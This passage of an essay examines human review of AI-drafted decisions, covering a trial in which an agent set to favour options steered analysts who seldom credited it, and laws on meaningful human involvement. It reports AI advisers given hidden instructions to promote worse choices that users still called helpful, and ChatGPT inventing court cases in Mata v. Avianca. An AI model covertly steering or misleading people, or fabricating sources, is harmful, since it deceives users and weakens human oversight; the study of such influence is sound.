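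The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured an option, the analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, but an effect of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.069). This could be read as support for human approval, since the analysts apparently still made the most important decision themselves.

The analysts kept less control over the recommendation than it seems, because the earlier choices largely determined it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before expanding the service. Suppose the service raised the yield per hectare by 5% but the yield per dollar by only 2%. An analyst who had accepted the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare would then recommend expansion, even if they made that final judgment entirely on their own. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could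 predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

A clinician who works from a summary that has already chosen the measure of recovery could be in the same position.

### Did the analysts do anything wrong?

Both options were defensible, so nobody who followed the agent made an error. This also wasn't automation bias as usually defined, because there was no evidence against the agent's choice for them to ignore. Most people will use one of two reasonable methods if a competent colleague makes a good case for it.

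The trial had no group of analysts working with a human colleague instead of the agent, so it can't show whether analysts would have been more independent of a person. KIberblick compares the results to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. People often anchor on each other's suggestions in meetings too.

More troubling, the analysts rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. After the task, they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they had to justify them, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

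Analysts who justify a choice without mentioning the agent aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally talk about hectares, just as a student explaining a proof doesn't usually mention who taught it to them. An analyst persuaded by a good argument from the agent could honestly regard it as their own reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish people who were persuaded from people who merely went along.

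However, professionals may be particularly unlikely to mention such influences. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students details of a house, including a manipulated asking price. The price affected the agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the house, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

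A reviewer's written reasons are not evidence that the reviewer thought independently. The data scientist Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence. An auditor who read the clinicians' notes at the insurer would also get an incomplete picture.

The trial was limited to one task and invented data. The analysts knew their methods well but not farming, and almost a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. The agent also had instructions to take a side, unlike an agent in ordinary use. A clinician who has treated hundreds of people after a fall would probably have firmer opinions about such cases than these analysts had about farms. However, more experience, more education and greater self-rated expertise did not reliably protect the analysts from the agent's influence.

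AI advice can also be designed to mislead. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each choice had one best option for the scenario, and some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial choices and 20 in emotional ones. More than three-quarters of the people who used them still called them helpful. The participants were ordinary users, not professional reviewers, but the result suggests that reviewer satisfaction may be a poor way for an organisation to measure its model.

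### Fewer mistakes and less variety

There is still a strong case for working with the agent. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median analyst took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

All 50 analysts in the randomised trial had the agent, and the coin tosses decided only what it would favour. People were therefore not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. Those differences could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap is large and current models are good at writing code.

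If most of the improvement is real, a manager would be foolish to give it up so that analysts could choose their own way of weighting farms. A badly flawed analysis is of no use to the cooperative, even if it is entirely the analyst's own work. Likewise, the insurer's patients would rather have a clinician who defers to a reliable model than one who independently misreads the file.

The drawback becomes clearer when many organisations use the same agent. In a separate test, the researchers ran the agent without telling it what to favour, and it picked the same five options in 91% of the runs. Five decisions with two options each have 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any particular one in about 3% of the runs. The agent's preferences varied between analysts in the trial and roughly cancelled out, but in ordinary use they would nearly all favour the same options.

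If fifty cooperatives then asked fifty analysts the same question and got matching answers, they might conclude that the matter was settled, even though the answers would be closer to one opinion than to fifty independent ones. The five employers who all use one model to screen applicants have the same problem, but here none of the answers is a mistake, so even a reviewer who caught every error would approve them.

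Variety among people isn't always worth protecting, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses a project in which many teams of social scientists analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis had found that the researchers' beliefs about the question were a major reason their answers differed. When two coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view, their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some of their methods, but not in the same direction as researchers who held that view.

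An analyst who follows an AI agent may give up some prejudice along with some independence. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the decision. It probably is when the analyst would otherwise choose a method based on politics, but probably isn't when a clinician would otherwise choose a measure of recovery based on years of watching people recover.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what the decision will be. An expert who has the right to decide but mostly approves what somebody else proposes has formal authority but may have little real authority. Similarly, a chief executive may have formal authority over which photocopier to buy, while the office manager, who has read the brochures, has real authority.

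In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project from several that look alike, and some would be disastrous. The superior can spend effort to find out which is best and succeeds with probability *E*. If the superior fails, the subordinate may still know the projects, with probability *e*, and will propose their own favourite. The superior approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate's favourite is also the superior's best project with probability *α*. If the best project is worth *B* to the superior, the superior can expect to gain

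*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

minus the cost of the effort. The subordinate has real authority whenever the superior knows nothing and the subordinate knows something, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. The superior never loses the power to say no.

The model also explains how much effort the superior will make. A little more effort raises *E*, and each unit of *E* is worth

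(1 − *α* × *e*) × *B*

If the subordinate knows the projects half the time and shares the superior's preference 80% of the time, studying the projects is worth 0.6 × *B* to the superior. If both figures rise to 95%, it is worth about 0.1 × *B*, a sixth as much. A superior with a good subordinate will sensibly stop checking, and one with too many subordinates to supervise will check even less.

If we treat the insurer's clinician as the superior and the model as the subordinate, the result is much the same as Bainbridge's, but the cause is different. Bainbridge thought that reliable machines wear down people's skill and attention. Here, a fully skilled and attentive clinician stops reading because reading has become a poor use of time. The comparison holds even if the model has no goals, as long as the option it tends to recommend isn't always the one the insurer, or the patient, would prefer.

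The incentive is even weaker for a real clinician, who spends the time but doesn't suffer the consequences of a wrong refusal. Although *B* is ten days of care for the patient, the clinician may gain little more than the satisfaction of having done the job properly.

The Anthropic trial even allows a rough estimate of who had real authority. Suppose that, for each decision, an analyst either adopted the agent's choice or chose without regard to it. Those in the second group would still have matched the agent half the time by luck. If *s* is the share of decisions that the agent settled, then

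*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2 = 0.86

which gives *s* = 0.72. On this assumption, the agent had real authority over almost three-quarters of the analytical decisions, and the analysts had formal authority over all of them. The same reasoning gives the agent direct control of about 17% of the final recommendations, with a wide margin of error, although its earlier choices had already done much to determine those.

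Aghion and Tirole's theory also fits the trial less well because it assumes that superiors approve a proposal because they know the subordinate is better informed. A chief executive, for example, would say that the office manager chose the photocopier. Most of the analysts did not describe their choices as this kind of deference, and people who don't notice that they have given up real authority have no reason to take it back.

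Reviewers can have the information to decide well and still lose real authority over the decision. The doctors and students who judged the heart sounds first had the right to decide, and their judgments were better than the failing machine's, but they still deferred to it in nearly half of the last ten cases. To keep real authority, they would also have needed some reason to believe that they were right and the machine was wrong, such as learning the correct answers to a few of the earlier sounds.

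## What the law accepts as real human involvement

A court has to judge human involvement from the organisation's evidence of who the reviewer was, what they could see, how long they took and whether they could have said no. It cannot rerun the decision to find out what the reviewer would have done without the model. Legal requirements also differ, so a reviewer's signature can satisfy one law but not another.

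The legal effect of human involvement varies from law to law. Under the data protection rules of the EU, Britain and California, the restrictions on automated decisions don't apply to a decision with real human involvement. The EU AI Act requires that someone be able to oversee a high-risk system. Several US states let only a clinician refuse care on medical grounds.

### When the score is already the decision

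Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

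The rule for health data is stricter. An automated decision can use such data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. A European insurer therefore could not refuse the ten days automatically just because doing so was necessary for its contract with the patient. This gives the insurer a strong reason to have a clinician sign.

In 2017, EU data protection authorities issued guidelines requiring human involvement to be more than token, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The guidelines rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let the insurer avoid the article by paying someone to click a button.

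The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

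The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether people got credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the woman, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

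The judgment matters for human approval because it changes when the decision happens. If the score is the decision, a bank employee who signs the refusal afterwards does not make that decision any less automated.

However, the Court did not examine how bank employees used the score or how much thought they would have had to give it for their involvement to count. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate companies. If a provider sold finished recommendations to insurers that nearly always followed them, the parallel would be close, and the provider itself might be making automated decisions. The parallel is weaker for an insurer that runs the model itself, because the patient can ask that insurer for an explanation. But a court could still use the idea of a determining role to judge whether the insurer's clinician did more than pass on the model's answer.

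According to Rijo, the CJEU held in February 2025 that organisations explaining a decision must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

### Reviews that did not count

Two disputes over Uber's drivers show how Article 22 applies when human review is minimal and when there is none. In the earlier one, Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had checked the software's findings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in April 2023. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The lower court had accepted the same reviews, so judges can disagree about whether a review was real. WageIndicator's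 *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers, which may have been relevant.

The later dispute was simpler because nobody reviewed the software's decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026, a little under half the maximum. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. In October, the European Data Protection Board noted in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that there was no final court decision.

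The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. The 2023 judgment suggests that this might not have been enough. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 in which the same authority expects the person assessing a case to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. By that standard, a clinician who carefully reads only the file the model read may still have done too little. Someone also has to ask about relevant facts that nobody has written down, such as the patient's lift being broken.

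### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 22 concerns a person's part in one decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of the whole system. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by an international law firm, sets out what the overseers must be able to do. If an employer's model ranks job applicants, a recruiter would have to be able to:

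- understand what the model can and can't do, and notice if it suddenly starts to put every nurse who trained abroad near the bottom
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of doing the job well or a better result than 80% of applicants
- disregard or override the ranking in any particular case
- stop the model altogether

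Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, which must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their oversight arrangements in that assessment.

These rules set strict requirements for what overseers must be able to do, but not for how well they do it. Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to remain aware of automation bias, but not that the recruiter resist it. The doctors and students who judged heart sounds could override the AI at any time but still accepted many of its errors.

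Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing and border control.

An employer could therefore comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. Its recruiters might understand the model, monitor it on a dashboard and be able to stop it at any time, while rejections go out automatically every evening. Although the recruiters oversee the system, nobody takes part in the decision to reject any particular applicant.

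Employers still have little official advice on how to meet the Act's oversight duties, which start in December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. In 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a checklist on human intervention. It covers training based on realistic scenarios, records of decisions and the authority to override or suspend a system. The checklist is addressed only to EU bodies, but the law firm DLA Piper also recommends it to companies.

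McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that companies must find a competent person with authority although nobody has explained exactly how. This is a little unfair, since Article 14 is fairly specific about what the person must be able to do, but it is a reasonable criticism of how little the Act says about the job itself, such as how many applicants one recruiter may oversee.

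### Britain's definition

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A model's draft assessment of how well a patient is recovering would almost certainly count as profiling.

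Organisations can now make more decisions automatically. Under Article 22C, they must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the data protection regulator describing the change as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

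Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or a basis in law. A British employer may therefore use a model to reject applicants if the employer provides the safeguards, but a British health insurer would find it much harder to use one to refuse the ten days.

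The government can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no one an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A clinician who could have opened the patient's file but never did would be enough human involvement to pass that test. Parliament presumably meant to require more than an opportunity when it wrote "meaningful" into Article 22A.

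The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in a report on recruitment how it would apply the word. *Meaningful human involvement* requires that a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one example, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

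The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The ICO would classify them differently if the manager had read every applicant's answers, weighed up the tool's ranking and considered other information such as CVs. Human involvement therefore has to be real for each applicant, and one hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions. Helping to design the scoring does not count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

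The ICO found evidence that employers' tools were often making decisions, although most of the employers it spoke to thought the tools only supported decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants, and employers could not consistently show how they had dealt with this. The ICO's more general guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), came out as a consultation draft on 31 March and will inform a statutory code of practice.

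Article 22C of the British rules gives applicants the right to comment on and contest a rejection made automatically by a model, but not one made by a manager after proper consideration, even if the model's score strongly influenced the manager. The law treats the manager's review as sufficient protection, which is reasonable only if the review is good.

### Inquiring into the tool as well as the case

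A person in Britain who loses a benefit or a council flat may also have an argument based on general public law. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq derives this argument from a dispute about schools. (This is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

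The case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

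Samiul Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official decides on a model's advice. The authority should make reasonable inquiries into the facts of the case and into whether the model is suitable and reliable. How far these inquiries must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the model.

This duty can address a failure that careful reading can't fix. A benefits officer who studies every file, talks to claimants and overrides the model when something looks wrong is meaningfully involved by the ICO's test. But if the office never checked whether the model works for self-employed people, whose income changes every month, it may still have decided their claims without information it needed.

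The duty is hard to enforce, however. In a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority mainly decides which inquiries to make. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, a test lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an authority that relies heavily on a model must know more about the model for its decision to be rational. Courts could adopt Huq's view without changing the law. But Craig's approach would help claimants more, because under Huq's they would still have to show that the missing information was so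 important that the decision was irrational without it, and they seldom know what tests an authority has run.

Law firms give similar advice. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were. Pinsent Masons points to a related rule, that officials must not give up a discretion the law has given them. If a council can offer a disabled resident anything from two to forty hours of care a week, but its software recommends twenty and lets staff answer only yes or no, the staff have lost most of their choices. The council would be acting unlawfully even if staff considered every recommendation carefully.

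None of this helps a patient against a private insurer, because these duties apply to bodies that exercise public powers.

### California's test, and refusals that only a clinician can make

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisionmaking technology received final approval on 23 September 2025, and Rijo gives 1 January 2027 as the date on which the duties begin. They cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must:

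- know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If nobody does all three, the business must tell people about the tool before using it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a person who can overturn it.

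The second requirement is the most useful because it rules out a review of the output alone. If a recruiter reads a model's page of reasons for rejecting a nurse, finds them convincing and signs, the recruiter has analysed nothing beyond that output. The rules may matter less to the health insurer, since California's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that other laws already protect.

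A different set of laws requires insurers to use human review and does not let them substitute extra safeguards. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

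Other states have different rules. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited the companies that review requests for care from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", although they may use one for administrative support.

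How these laws apply to a generated draft is unclear. In California, the insurer can argue that its model only recommended refusing the ten days and that the clinician made the refusal. That argument is sound if the clinician considered the patient's history, but much weaker if the clinician read only the draft. In Texas, a patient could argue that a system that wrote the reasons for a refusal partly made the decision, while the insurer would call the draft administrative support.

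State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so two patients in the same Californian facility may have different protection.

### The insurer's clinician under these tests

For all their differences, these rules look for much the same things in a reviewer. The table applies them to the clinician who has to approve the draft about the ten days:

| Element | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
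|---|---|---|
| Competence | Experience of rehabilitation, and training in the mistakes the model makes | A medical licence in an unrelated specialty |
| Information | The patient's file, the facility's request and a way to ask questions | The draft and its summary |
| Time | Long enough to read what matters in this file | A target that the clinician can meet only by skipping the file |
| Authority | The power to approve all ten days | The power to recommend approval to a manager who usually says no |
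| Actual consideration | Comparing the draft with the file before signing | Reading the borderline cases and glancing at the clear refusals |

The clinician needs all five. If a manager reverses every override, giving a rehabilitation specialist an hour for each file does not help the patient. A clinician who never opens the file fails the ICO's test, even with full authority and plenty of time.

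Time differs from the other factors because none of these laws sets a minimum, so it matters mainly as evidence. If a file has 60 pages and the insurer's log shows that the clinician signed 40 seconds after opening it, a well-written note of reasons is unlikely to persuade a court that the clinician considered the case. Seven minutes would be harder to judge, because an experienced clinician may know which few pages to read.

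A reviewer's authority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. DLA Piper describes workplaces where reviewers have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. If the insurer's software lets a clinician accept a refusal with one click but requires a written explanation for an override, the clinician still has the power to approve the ten days. Whether that power is enough would depend on how often the extra work deters clinicians from using it, which the insurer may never have checked.

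In Europe, the insurer would have to produce much of this evidence itself because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, as the CJEU stressed in SCHUFA. A patient can't be expected to know what was on the clinician's screen.

### How much agreement is too much?

If the patient's lawyer discovers that the insurer's clinicians approve 99% of the model's drafts, no law described here specifies whether that is too many. In SCHUFA, a low score led to refusal in "almost all cases", but the Court gave no percentage. In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation, which leaves open how often a careful reviewer may agree with one. DLA Piper notes that when reviewers almost never override a system, it may be performing excellently, or they may be relying on it too much.

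A 99% agreement rate means little without the model's error rate. If a share *e* of the model's drafts are wrong and clinicians override a share *o*, at least *e* − *o* of all drafts are wrong and still get through. If clinicians override 1% of drafts and the model is wrong in 2%, at least 1 wrong draft in 100 gets through, and the clinicians may be doing well. If the model is wrong in 20%, at least 19 in 100 get through, and something has plainly failed. A court could therefore treat 99% agreement as a reason to ask for evidence, but it should not treat it as proof that nobody read the files.

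A reviewer may also have good reason to defer to a model that is reliably more accurate. The ICO's test seems to allow this if the clinician considers whether the model's answer is appropriate for the particular patient. A policy of always accepting the model's answer would fail the test, even if it led to fewer errors than the clinician's own judgment. The law would then require a review that made decisions worse, unless the insurer could use the model openly as an automated system with safeguards.

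Influence that the reviewer doesn't notice is even harder for the law to address. The analysts who usually adopted the choices of Anthropic's coding agent were trained, had the data and were free to disagree. If they had been deciding about people, their work would probably have passed most of these tests. Only the idea of a determining role in SCHUFA and the British instruction to consider how far profiling produced the decision concern the model's effect on the result, not just the reviewer's conduct. Neither includes a way to measure that effect, and a court that saw only the analysts' written reasons would seldom find the agent mentioned.

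## Who answers for a decision that a model drafted and a person approved

Suppose the insurer's clinician passes all of these tests. The clinician is a rehabilitation specialist who reads the whole file, takes 20 minutes over it, and has the power to approve the ten days but refuses them. The patient goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks a hip. The model's draft had overstated how well the patient could walk, and the clinician missed the mistake. The family wants someone to answer for the wrong decision.

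Someone who asks who answers for a decision could want an explanation, someone to blame or compensation. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to an explanation, and to bear the consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. A person is morally responsible for a decision if they deserve blame or credit for it. Someone is legally liable for a decision if the law can make them pay compensation or punish them for it.

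Liability, blame and the duty to explain a decision can each arise without the others. The insurer might owe the family money even if none of its staff deserved blame, because some kinds of liability don't depend on fault. A clinician who signed without reading would deserve blame even if the refusal was right and nobody had a claim. A manager might have to explain the refusal to a regulator, and do so well enough that nothing further happened.

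*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. AI can make it harder to find anyone who deserves blame. It can leave a doctor unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient, or a public agency unable to explain a decision to citizens because outside contractors built the system. The fourth gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job. Organisations that promise human approval often seem to be thinking mainly of blame, though a patient who has fallen would have gained more from someone who felt responsible for preventing the fall.

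### "A computer can never be held accountable"

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to people comes from a page supposedly used in IBM's staff training in 1979. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), someone found the page among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archives could not locate a copy. Willison believes the image first appeared online in February 2017. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), published on IBM's own website, attributes the line to a 1979 training manual.

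If accountability includes bearing consequences, it is hard to dispute that a model can't be held accountable. It can produce an explanation, but it can't lose its licence or pay damages. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that social punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and that we can monitor and correct computers more easily than people. This argument has some merit. An insurer that discovers its model overlooks walking frames might fix the problem for every patient within a week, whereas retraining 300 clinicians could take a year. But someone has to look for the fault, and an insurer that saves money on wrongful refusals may not look very hard unless it has to answer for them.

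If a computer can't answer for a decision, a person or an organisation must, but it doesn't follow that a person has to approve the decision first. People often answer for things they didn't decide, as a dog's owner does when the dog bites someone.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even though no employee had approved it. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable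 care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

Money could make up for most of what happened to Moffatt, but it can't do that for someone with a broken hip, whose family may care more about whether anyone was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias named the idea that there may be nobody to blame, and argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary products, somebody usually meets these conditions. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

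A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and the people using it had no control over it. Matthias argues that such machines cause harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

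In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers closing the responsibility gap through human approval, where an expert checks the machine's output and accepts responsibility for it, but dismisses this as "the trivial solution". The software was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if an expert were available to check every machine, the machines would be unnecessary.

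The argument in Matthias's footnote is too hasty when applied to an insurer, which already employs clinicians and uses the model to speed up their work. But the tension it describes is real, because the more time the model saves, the less the clinician is likely to know about the decision they are answering for.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that learning machines created the responsibility gap. Companies and bureaucracies have long caused harm through the combined actions of many people, none of whom clearly deserves the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI involves more people and makes their combined effect harder to foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both the view that the gap is new and can't be closed, and the view that it is a false problem. They also doubt that a single fix, such as a more explainable model or a new liability law, would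 solve it.

### Knowledge and control

A reviewer can close the responsibility gap only if it would be fair to hold the reviewer responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what that takes in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were writing mainly about weapons, over which many governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information and options needed to control the result. Their theory sets two conditions for meaningful control.

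The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the whole system, including its people, must respond to the human reasons that matter and to the facts that bear on them. One of their examples is a military system that checks whether children are present at a target. It must detect any children who are there and must not report children who aren't. For the insurer, we could ask whether the decision would have changed if the patient had fallen on the stairs last Tuesday. If the insurer would have sent the refusal either way, the process fails this condition, no matter how many clinicians signed the refusal.

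Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

Tracing can lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a clinician who freely agrees to check 200 files a day, knowing that nobody could read them all, may share the blame for a mistake in the 170th. Tracing can also lead to someone else. A pilot should check an aircraft's systems before relying on them, but has to trust engineers and inspectors for most of what lies behind the instruments. If they did their jobs badly, the pilot may be blameless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven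 add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to make these checks.

This explains well why a person's presence isn't enough. But the second condition requires only one suitable person, who might be an engineer at the provider, unknown to the patient. A system could meet this condition and the insurer could still blame the wrong person.

Different kinds of responsibility also require different degrees of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law that made reviewers criminally responsible for every wrong output would be unfair to many of them and hard to enforce.

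Some reviewers do have knowledge and control. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca did not check the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the court's rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

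LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT or written the filing, so this is close to a pure case of responsibility for approving someone else's draft. The penalty seems fair, because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a published decision exists. The lawyers also stood by the invented cases even after their opponents and the court questioned them, which weighed heavily with the judge. The clinician who spent 20 minutes on a file and missed one misleading sentence also signed, but is in a quite different position.

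### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person blamed for a failure could have done little to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators believed there was too much water because of a misleading reading. They shut off the emergency pumps, which led to a partial meltdown. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to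 take shortcuts when testing valves.

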